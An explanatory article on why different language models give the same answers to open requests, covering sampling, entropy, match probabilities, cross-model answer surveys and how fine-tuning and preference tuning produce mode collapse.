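# Why different language models give the same "random" word: convergence, mode collapse and tournament sampling

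## How does a language model choose a word, and when should two choices match?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Models from different companies often give the same answer to requests that thousands of answers would satisfy. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, sent 105 models from more than twenty developers the prompt "Pick a word. Reply with one word only.", up to eight times each, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, put the vocabulary of a young adult speaker of American English at 30,000 to 100,000 words, any of which would have been a correct reply.

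Different models can also give the same longer answer. In the forum post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, a user describes asking OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a funny joke. All three replied that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. When the user asked each model for five more jokes, only one further joke appeared twice. The user had expected the first replies to vary more, since the web offers many likely replies to such a request. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on how a model chooses its words.

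### Drawing a word

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Together, these probabilities are called the next-token distribution. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, which cuts the vocabulary down to four words, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

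The software then uses these probabilities to pick a single token, usually by chance. It generates a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 gives "all", one from 0.44 up to 0.77 gives "the", one from 0.77 up to 0.92 gives "your", and anything higher gives "that", so a draw of 0.61 yields "the". The software adds the token to the text, runs the model on the longer text and draws again, until a special token ends the reply. A word made of several tokens takes several draws, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens drawn gives the probability of the whole word, so a model has a distribution over words as well as over tokens.

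The numbers used in the draw are pseudorandom. A formula computes them from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Raschka illustrates this in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* with a sentence about cold weather that could continue almost equally well with "gray" or "overcast". With fresh random numbers, each word comes up about half the time. One fixed seed gives "overcast" every time and another gives "gray" every time, even though the model's probabilities don't change.

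Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token distribution before the model samples a token. Greedy decoding, which is temperature 0, always takes the most probable token.

Variety is unwanted when a prompt has one right answer. Raschka also simulates 10,000 draws for the word after "the capital of Germany is", with nearly all the probability on "Berlin", and gets "Berlin" 9,997 times. If two models both answer "Berlin", the fact that it is correct is enough to explain their agreement. "Pick a word" has no right answer, so agreement on it must have another cause.

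### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, one after another. After each miss, the training program adjusts the model's weights so that the correct token becomes more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Jurafsky and Martin cite a case from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, in which a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced a second request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. The second request is a reasonable guess at what comes next in a list of such requests, but it does not answer the first.

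Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model further on example conversations. The model still learns to predict the next token, but it is trained only on predicting the tokens of the reply. Preference tuning then trains the model on judgements of which reply is better. In the simplest version, the model produces two replies to a prompt, a person or another model marks the better one, and training raises the probability of that reply and lowers the probability of the other. The common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Many models are then trained with more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. All training after the base model is called post-training.

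All these stages act on the same thing. They leave the drawing procedure alone and change the distribution from which it draws.

### Measuring how spread out a distribution is

Some distributions put nearly everything on one word and others spread it widely. Entropy expresses the difference as a single number, in bits:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of word x, and the sum runs over all words. −log₂ p(x) measures how surprising word x is, and equals 1 bit for a word with probability 1/2 and about 10 bits for a word with probability 1/1000. Entropy is the average surprise over many draws.

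If a model gives 1,000 words the same probability, 0.001 each, every word carries log₂ 1,000 bits of surprise, so the entropy is about 10 bits, as much as ten tosses of a fair coin. Suppose another model puts 0.9 on one word and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 100 words, so that each of those also has probability 0.001. The most likely word contributes 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.14 bits, to the entropy, and the hundred rare words together contribute 0.1 × 10, or about 1 bit. The total is about 1.1 bits, little more than a single coin toss, although the model can give 101 answers.

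Entropy does not depend on which word is most likely. If "lantern" replaced "serendipity" in the second model and every probability stayed the same, the entropy would still be 1.1 bits. Low entropy therefore shows that a model has a strong favourite, but not whether another model has the same one.

### The chance of a match

Suppose one model gives word x with probability p(x) and another gives it with probability q(x), and each model makes its draw independently of the other. Both then give x with probability p(x)q(x). Adding this up over all words gives the chance that they match on any word at all:

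P(match) = Σ p(x)q(x)

If two models each spread their probability evenly over the same 1,000 words, they match once in a thousand tries. If both give the same word a probability of 0.9, that word alone produces a match 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Neither model needs to have access to the other's answer, and their random numbers can be unrelated.

If the two models put 0.9 on different words, they rarely match, even though each is as predictable as before. If each spreads its remaining 0.1 evenly over 100 words, including the other model's top word, they match about 0.2% of the time. Even if each put all of its remaining 0.1 on the other's top word, they would match only 18% of the time.

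An explanation of matching answers therefore has to settle three questions:

- How peaked is each model's distribution?
- Do the peaks of different models fall on the same word?
- Are the draws independent?

Training is the natural place to look for what determines how peaked the distributions are and where their peaks fall. The formula above also holds only if the draws are independent, which depends on the random numbers rather than the distributions.

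Draws from different models are not independent if they share random numbers, in which case they are called coupled draws. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) treat each draw as a function of the distribution and a noise value. Each model normally gets its own noise, but they ran several models with the same random seed so that none would have better luck than another when their abilities were compared. With coupled draws, two models with identical distributions produce the same token every time, even if the distribution is flat. The set-up assumes that the models use the same list of tokens.

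Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out, however, that coupling changes only how the answers of different models pair up. Over many draws with fresh noise, each model still gives every word as often as it did before, so shared random numbers can make two models give "lantern" on the same draw but cannot make either model give it more often in the long run.

There is also a limit to how often coupled draws can match. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, analyse two parties who hold different distributions, p and q, and cannot communicate, but see the same random numbers. The highest possible match rate is the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum over all words of the smaller of p(x) and q(x). A simple method often comes close to this limit. Each word gets one shared random number u between 0 and 1, and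 each party picks the word with the smallest value of −ln(u) divided by that party's own probability for the word. A word with a high u is therefore likely to be picked by both.

In one of their examples, the first party splits its probability evenly between two words, and the second splits it evenly among the same two and a third. Independent draws would match one time in three. With shared random numbers the parties match two times in three, which is the ceiling for that pair. The same arithmetic for the distributions used above gives these figures:

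| Distributions of the two models | Match rate, independent draws | Highest possible match rate, coupled draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally likely words, the same for both | 0.1% | 100% |
| 0.9 on the same word, the rest spread alike over 100 words | 81% | 100% |
| 0.9 on different words, the rest spread over 100 words including the other's favourite | 0.2% | 10% |

Coupling greatly increases agreement between flat distributions, but only modestly increases it between peaked distributions that share a favourite. In the shared-favourite case, each model picks the favourite 90% of the time, so both must pick it at least 80% of the time however their draws are arranged. When the favourites differ, coupling cannot produce frequent agreement. Coupling could occur in practice because some text watermarks compute the random numbers for each draw from a secret key and the preceding words.

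### Repetition and agreement

Within-model repetition means that one model gives the same answer each time someone asks. Between-model agreement means that different models give the same answer to the same prompt. The two are easy to confuse in discussions of "mode collapse", the loss of variety when training moves most of a model's probability onto one or a few answers. The matching formula uses two models' distributions to calculate agreement. Using one model's distribution twice gives that model's repetition rate, Σ p(x)².

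A model can consistently repeat its own answer without agreeing with other models. Parikh found that most models favour cheddar when asked to name a cheese, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" in all eight runs.

A pooled figure such as the 46% for "serendipity" cannot separate the two facts. Suppose every model in one large group gives "serendipity" in 46% of its replies, while in another large group 46% of the models always give it and the rest never do. In both groups, the word makes up 46% of all answers, and two different models picked at random both say it about 21% of the time (0.46 × 0.46). The difference shows only when the same model is asked repeatedly. After saying "serendipity" once, a model from the first group will say it again 46% of the time, while a model from the second group will always say it again. This is one reason to ask each model eight times.

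Repeating a prompt to one model also gives a baseline for judging its agreement with another. AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same?* compared lists of events generated by several chatbots. On average, two lists from ChatGPT shared 18 events out of 100, while a list from ChatGPT and one from Google's Gemini shared 14. Against that baseline, 14 is a large overlap, because ChatGPT resembled Gemini almost as much as it resembled itself. Overlap between lists is a looser measure than a match between single words, but the same kind of comparison works for both.

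When two models each draw a single word independently, they cannot agree more often than the average of their own repetition rates. The square of p(x) − q(x) is never negative, so p(x)q(x) is never larger than the average of p(x)² and q(x)², and summing over all words gives the limit. Two models can therefore agree often only if at least one of them often repeats itself, but the gouda case shows that models can repeat themselves without agreeing. If two models agreed more often than that average, by more than chance could explain in a limited sample, their draws would not be independent. The comparison works only if the repetition rates are measured with fresh random numbers for every draw, because a model running on a fixed seed will repeat itself however flat its distribution is.

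## How often do different models give the same answer?

One-word answers are the easiest to compare because they either match or don't. Parikh designed the One-Word Census around them. The 96 prompts in its third version, from October 2026, are "Pick a word" and 95 requests for one example of a category, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The categories range from tools and cheeses to painters, virtues and car brands. The design calls for giving each model each prompt eight times, each time in a new conversation with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer can put before a user's request). Parikh requested a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a model's distribution unchanged.

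The 105 models were released over about five years. OpenAI's range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, and Anthropic's range from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 5.5. The set also includes Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, 27 models from Chinese companies, and a few open models that volunteers have retrained to play characters. Parikh collected some of the answers in July 2026 and the rest in September and early October.

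A program put every reply into lower case, removed the punctuation and kept only the last word, so "A common color is blue." counted as "blue". It also merged plurals and variant spellings. No one had to judge whether two answers were similar enough to count as the same. Of the planned runs, 97% (78,348) produced a usable answer.

### One favourite per category

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers from all the models. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. The table shows a selection of categories from across the range.

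| Request | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a mineral | quartz | 98% |
| Name a tree | oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | hammer | 95% |
| Name a vegetable | carrot | 92% |
| Name a painter | Picasso | 59% |
| Pick a word | serendipity | 46% |
| Name a gemstone | diamond | 30% |
| Name a virtue | honesty | 23% |

"Pick a word" is in the lower half of the table, but its 46% is the most surprising figure there. Almost any word would be a valid answer, whereas a person asked to name a desert has only a few famous ones to choose from. Of the models' 816 usable answers, 372 were "serendipity". The next most common were "apple" (44), "ephemeral" (30), "hello" (25) and "lantern" (24), and there were only 122 different words in total. Two answers drawn at random match about 21% of the time, compared with about 90% for trees.

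Parikh split the panel to check whether a few odd or weak models could be distorting the results. The 87 models from the larger American, Chinese and business-software companies agreed more than the full panel did. Their most common answer had an average share of 64%, and "serendipity" had a share of 49%. Among the other 18 models, mostly small or retrained ones, those figures were 56% and 28%. The two groups had the same most common answer in 82 of the 96 categories, so small models add rare answers to the pool but don't account for the common ones.

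The instruction to use one word might also push models towards the most obvious answer. Parikh sent the whole panel the same requests without it ("Name a tree.") and recorded the first answer each model settled on in its reply. "Oak" made up 94% of answers with the instruction and 95% without it. "Apple" went from 83% to 84%, "blue" from 81% to 77% and "rose" from 93% to 85%. Names of people were the exception. "Picasso" was the most common one-word answer, but "Vincent van Gogh" was the most common when models could write a full name.

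### How far each model departs from the others

Pooled shares hide the differences between models. To bring them out, Parikh scores each model by its answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unlikely its answers are, judged by what all the other models said. For a single answer a, the score is

s(a) = −log₂ [(n(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n(a) is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave to the prompt, and V is the number of distinct answers from all the models, including the one being tested. Adding 1 to the count prevents an answer that no other model gave from having a probability of zero, which would make its score infinite. A model's score is the average of s(a) over all its answers.

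Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers to "Name a tree", naming ten different trees in all, and 790 of the answers were "oak". A model that says "oak" then scores −log₂(791/842), or 0.09 bits. It would score 7.7 bits for a tree that the others named three times, and 9.7 bits for a tree that none of them named.

This score uses the same surprise, −log₂ p(x), as entropy, but takes the probabilities from the other models' answers instead of the model's own distribution. Each extra bit means the model's answers are, on average, half as likely among the others, so a score of 3 bits corresponds to a typical probability of 1/8.

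Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest score, 1.00 bits, which means the other models give its typical answer about half the time. Microsoft's Phi-4 has the highest, 5.30 bits, so the others give its typical answer about one time in 40. Most models are much closer to the bottom of that range than to the top. Models from leading American companies and from Chinese companies are almost equally conventional, averaging 1.54 bits (53 models) and 1.59 bits (27 models). Small open models average 2.33 bits, and models tuned to play characters average 2.50.

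A model can score high either because it has steady favourites that differ from other models' or because its answers vary so much that many are rare words. To help distinguish these cases, Parikh also reports how often a model avoids the panel's most common answer and how many different answers it gives to the same prompt. The table converts the second figure into the number of different answers in eight runs, where 1 would mean that the model always gave the same answer.

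| Model | Surprisal (bits) | Answers that differ from the panel's favourite | Different answers in eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 73% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 55% | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 43% | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 41% | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 35% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.20 | 30% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 21% | 1.2 |

Almost every model in the panel repeats its own answers often, with a typical model giving only about two different answers in eight runs. The models vary more in how often they agree with each other. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, repeat themselves equally often, but Fable departs from the common answer more. When Parikh asked for a fruit, Fable answered "mango" in all eight runs, while most models answered "apple".

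Much of Phi-4's score comes from answers that no other model gave, which make up 32% of its total. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found that 15 were correct but obscure, such as "pectolite" for a mineral. Most of the other seven did not fit the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

The panel's favourite answers are a firmer finding than any one model's rank. A model's score depends on which other models are in the panel, and the margins of error of neighbouring models overlap, so a difference of a few places means little. The top and bottom of the ranking are more stable. When Parikh scored the models against 200 random groups of 15, the same three models always came out on top and Claude Opus 4.5 was usually last. Dropping the one-word instruction changed the ranking more, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between the two versions (1 would mean an identical order and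 0 no relation).

### Are newer models more alike?

In several product lines, newer models give more conventional answers, which lowers their scores. OpenAI's scores fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google's fell from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Grok and Alibaba's Qwen also moved towards the common answers. Anthropic's scores first fell from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, but then rose to between 1.67 and 1.98 for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Other recent Claude models, such as Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, stayed near the bottom of the range. DeepSeek's scores vary with no clear trend.

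Across six major providers, Parikh found a weak tendency for later models to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between release order and score. However, that figure mixes large and small models, since a company's early entry in the panel may be its flagship and a later one its cheap, fast version. Among models of the same tier, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily produce. The evidence therefore supports a decline in four product lines and a partial reversal in Claude, but not a general tendency for models to grow more alike.

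Over shorter periods the answers are very stable. Parikh compared the answers 41 models gave to the same 31 prompts in July and in autumn. The distributions differed between the two periods by about as little as two random halves of the same data do. Only two favourites changed, the gemstone from sapphire to diamond and the insect from ant to butterfly.

### Do people agree as much?

People asked to name a desert would probably give some of the same answers too. To see how much they agree, Parikh used lists that the psychologists Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky published in 2004. They had asked American undergraduates for examples of many categories and recorded each student's first example. Twenty of those categories also appear in the census.

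On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers but 31% of the students' first responses. At those rates, two answers from the models would both be "oak" about 90% of the time, compared with about 10% for the first responses of two students.

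Models also rarely give some answers that are common among people. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of the students but appeared only 3 times in 828 model answers. "Tomato" was the first vegetable named by 11% of the students but made up only 0.2% of the models' answers. Models might give "tomato" less often because it is botanically a fruit, but that reason doesn't apply to "orange".

People agreed more than the models did in only two categories, occupations and countries. The difference for occupations is negligible, with "doctor" making up 33% of people's answers and 32% of the models'. For countries, 66% of the students named the United States because they lived there. The models, which have no home country, named it only twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others.

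The two procedures differ in ways that matter for the comparison:

- The students listed as many examples as they could, and only the first one counts here. The models gave a single word and knew that only one was wanted.
- Each student contributes one first response per category, while each model contributes up to eight answers.
- In six categories the psychologists had used different wording, so Parikh repeated those prompts in the original wording, but with only 44 models. Such details can have large effects: "diamond" takes 30% of answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the category is "a precious stone".
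- The shared categories tend to have an obvious example. The models' average of 69% on them is higher than their median of 58% over the whole census.
- The students were a narrow group, and a broader sample of people would probably have given more varied answers.

Because the models gave unequal numbers of answers, Parikh counted one vote per model, for its most frequent answer. This also removes most of the ambiguity of the pooled shares, because a model can no longer add to the count by repeating itself. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models' leading answer won 75% of their votes, while the students' leading answer made up 34% of their first responses. The models' answers were as varied as 2.2 equally popular answers would be, and the students' were as varied as 8.9. Models and students shared a leading answer in only 5 of the 14 categories, although 92% of the models' votes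 went to an answer that at least one student had given.

The difference in procedure alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Models choose from the same answers as people do, but they converge on far fewer of them, and often on different ones than people do.

### Longer answers

Most requests to a chatbot call for more than one word, and long replies seldom match exactly, so researchers often compare them using sentence embeddings. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

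Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, applied this method on a large scale. They took 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and selected 100 of them as a test set. They tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times, for a total of 125,000 replies from those 25 models. They set the temperature to 1.0 and drew each token from the most likely candidates that together made up 90% of the probability.

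Replies from the same model were very similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of model and request pairs. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, averaged 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Some of the overlap was word for word. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a self-help page, starting with "Empower Your Journey", but that example does not show agreement between companies.

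For each request, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 replies most similar to one another from the 1,250 that the 25 models had written. These 50 replies came from about eight different models on average. In their best-known example, the models were asked for a metaphor about time. When the researchers plotted the replies in two dimensions, two groups stood out, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

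### What the similarity scores mean

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a point of comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported that random pairs of replies score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that such pairs usually answer different requests. One reply might introduce an invented religion while the other explains the effects of doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two sensible replies to the same request will be more alike than such a pair, since they share a subject, a vocabulary and often a length. Jiang and colleagues now describe the 0.1 to 0.2 range as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

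Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. If such pairs also score close to 0.8, a high score does not show that two models expressed the same idea. They sorted the original replies of 43 models by idea in two ways. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea of each reply in a sample of 100 per request. For 50 requests, a clustering program grouped the replies by their embeddings.

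Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 by the first method, with 20% above 0.8, and 0.72 by the second, with 32% above 0.8. Among replies to different requests, only about 0.05% of pairs were above 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes simply from answering the same request.

Part of the effect remains after this test. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But both replies in each pair came from the same model, so the 61% is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different models agree. The average scores between different models start at 0.71, which is about what two different ideas would score. The pairs of models that average near 0.82 are clearly above that level,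 but the scores alone do not show how often they had the same idea.

The count of eight models among the 50 most similar replies is also hard to interpret. The count would be 1 if every model wrote in a completely distinct way, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the replies showed no trace of which model wrote them. Eight is closer to the first case, but nobody has measured what the count would be for 25 varied human writers.

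Metaphors about time provide firmer evidence because one can directly count what they compare time to. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label the comparison in each reply. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 new replies from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and in 90.2% of 2,150 of the original replies, from 43 open models. The weaver was much rarer than the original plot suggested, appearing in 3.3% of the replies from open models, behind the thief at 4.5%. Schaeffer and colleagues thus reject the description of two clusters, but their count confirms a single dominant answer. The count is also closer to the census than the embedding scores are, because it records whether each reply uses a river.

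Time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tested, though, which also included love, silence and travel. Across all twelve, the most common idea appeared in 48% of the replies that could be assigned to an idea. That is well below 80%, but still a large share for a request with no right answer.

No comparison with people exists for these longer replies. People might also favour "Time is a river", a very old metaphor that Schaeffer and colleagues trace to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human replies to three prompts, but dropped the results because they suspected that most participants had used a language model. So far, the evidence that models agree more than people do comes only from short answers.

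### Smaller tests

Several informal tests cover other kinds of request. They use fewer models or fewer prompts than the census, and their methods are less thorough.

*You can't ask an LLM to be "more random"* (Browne, 2026) asked three models 100 times each for a random number between 1 and 10. GPT-4o gave 7 in 92 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 90 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in all 100. If each draw was independent, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would match at least 83% of the time, compared with 10% for two fair ten-sided dice. The models are now old, and Browne works for Springboards, which sells AI tools on the promise of more varied output.

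The favourite number changes with the range. When Mihalik asked for a number from 1 to 6 in *Picking a Random Number*, every major company in the test had at least one model that always gave 4. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* describes a test in which forty fresh copies of one Claude model all gave 37 when asked for a number from 1 to 100. Because this test used only one model, it shows repetition within that model but not whether other models would also give 37.

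Requests for advice produce strong favourites too. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 replies to everyday questions from 65 models made by 30 companies. When he asked for a book that will change your life, 73% of the answers were Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning*. When he asked what to study, 90% recommended computer science. Of the answers that named an investment for 10,000 dollars, 98% named an index fund. Neely adds that an independent recount of the data gave slightly different figures but the same pattern. Unlike "Pick a word", these questions have some answers that are better than others. Many financial advisers would also suggest an index fund, so agreement on it is less puzzling than agreement on a single book.

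In *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, Schipper (2026) gave 19 models up to ten naming briefs each, for a total of 505 runs. The briefs included a word game, an invoicing service and the heroine of a fantasy novel. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered all ten briefs five times each, with ten names per run, for a total of 450 suggestions per brief. They suggested only 112 different names for the word game, and 317 for the heroine. For five of the ten briefs, all nine models suggested at least one of the same names, such as "Ledgerly" for the invoicing service and "Spikewatch" for a program that monitors log files.

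Each model had fifty chances to suggest such a name, so a shared name may not have been any model's first choice. First choices agreed less for some briefs. "Merge Conflict", the most common first suggestion for a podcast about software, came first in 9 of 45 runs, but "Wordfall" came first for the word game in 33 of 59 runs across all 19 models. The count also depends on what qualifies as the same name. Most of the heroine's 317 full names are different, but "Isolde" appears in 35 of the 45 runs.

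Longer lists leave more room for differences because a model has to go beyond its first choice. AlgorithmWatch asked models for 200 historical dates at a time, and the lists from different models overlapped only partly. A few events still appeared in almost every list, including the destruction of Hiroshima. The fall of Angkor in 1431 did not appear once among more than 70,000 events.

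## How does training make one answer dominant?

The models in the census mostly repeat themselves, but base models vary much more. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 factual questions from both Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and its base model, then grouped answers with similar wording. The ten answers fell into an average of 9.3 groups for the base model and 3.6 for the finished model. This loss of variety is called mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a set.

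Parikh credits Janus with the earliest description of mode collapse in models tuned with RLHF, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2022 as *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Complaints about generic replies are older. In 2016, Li, Galley and colleagues proposed a way to make the replies of earlier neural conversation models more diverse.

The collapse can be almost total. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models were supposed to choose evenly among several options but picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap between the model's scores for the options amounted to odds of more than a million to one.

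Both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning can produce odds like these, but they do so in different ways.

### Supervised fine-tuning

For each example request, supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p(y*), which raises the probability of the reference reply y*. Because probabilities sum to 1, this lowers the total probability of all other replies. *TMS* (2026) points out that these include good replies, because most requests come with only one reference reply even when many would be valid. On a set of mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning made the model's first attempt correct more often but sharply reduced the entropy of its answers over repeated attempts.

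The training method pushes a model to match the distribution of answers in its examples, whether narrow or broad. If 100 training examples answered "Name a tree" with "oak" 50 times, "maple" 30 times and "willow" 20 times, the average loss would be lowest for a model that gave those words 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning made some models more varied and others less, bringing them closer to the variety of their training data. The narrowing therefore depends on the examples. A typical set teaches a single style of helpful, tidy reply, and developers often use existing models to write part of it. Fortier, Chen and West note in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that a model trained on such text can inherit the lack of variety of the model that wrote it.

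Fine-tuning also changes how the model treats the text before the answer. A base model has learned to continue documents by many authors, so its answers depend heavily on the kind of document it seems to be continuing. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, measured this on 15 tasks, such as giving a random digit, rolling a die or naming a prime number under 50. For each task they wrote 100 openings in different styles, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to "According to my calculations, the number is". They collected 2,000 valid answers to each opening from two open models, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, at four points in training.

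In the base models, one opening for the digit task produced a peak at 7 and another produced a peak at 1. After supervised fine-tuning, almost all the openings produced the same distribution. It closely matched one the base model had already produced for one opening, which Samanta and colleagues call the seed. They compare the process to a liquid freezing around a seed crystal.

The best match among 100 distributions will be fairly close, so Samanta and colleagues added a check. They divided the seed's distance from the fine-tuned model's least similar distribution by its distance from the base model's least similar distribution. The ratio was low, which means the fine-tuned model's distributions had gathered around the seed, while the base model's had been widely scattered. For more open requests, such as a random colour name, 100 openings were not enough to find a seed.

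Fortier and colleagues tested how little training it takes to bring out a favourite answer. They fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, then asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model's favourite comparison made up 39% of its answers on average across the five topics, although none of the 30 training metaphors dealt with those topics or used the comparisons the researchers later counted. The model had learned the form of the answer from this training, but not its favourite comparison.

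Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each topic to the training set. When the added metaphor was the model's existing favourite, the favourite's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it was something implausible, such as "Time is a sandwich", the model never repeated it, and the old favourite still had a 32% share. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one. Their follow-up weakens that conclusion, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor after they put five to seven copies into the training set. Commercial training sets are also far larger, and a common answer can easily appear in one many times.

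Base models can collapse onto one answer even without fine-tuning. When Fortier and colleagues asked the Llama base model to complete a plain sentence about time, it compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence, it chose a river 87% of the time. Giving it three well-known metaphors as examples had a similar effect, but with three less conventional ones, 71% of the answers were neither a river nor a thief. The base model strongly favours one answer in some contexts but not in others, and fine-tuning keeps it in a context where it does.

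### What preference tuning aims at

Preference tuning gives each reply y a reward R(y), a score for how much raters would like it, and changes the model to raise the average reward of its replies rather than to imitate a reference reply. If raising the average reward were the only aim, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring reply every time, even if the next one scored only slightly lower. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to this goal of maximising average reward.

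Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the probability of a reply before preference tuning and π(y) its probability afterwards. Training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the two distributions move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

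The best distribution follows from a short calculation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in full. The probabilities must add up to 1, and a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier) enforces this. At the maximum, a small change in any π(y) makes no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero:

R(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

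Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every reply. Taking the exponential of both sides gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward, then scales the results to add up to 1. DPO aims at the same optimum without training a separate reward model.

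Suppose a model starts out giving replies A and B half the time each. Raters like A slightly more, so its reward is 0.1 higher, and β is 0.05. The odds of A against B become exp(0.1/0.05) = exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, which turns the 50/50 split into 88/12. The entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.5 bits. With a β of 0.1, the same reward gap would give 73/27, and with a β of 0.02, more than 99/1.

These figures describe the target, which actual training may not reach. But a better training algorithm would only get closer to the target, so it would not restore the variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings specify a target with a single peak, and they identify two reasons.

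A weak penalty can make one answer dominant. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β, the penalty's weight. At that value, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by exp(10), or about 22,000, so the target distribution puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

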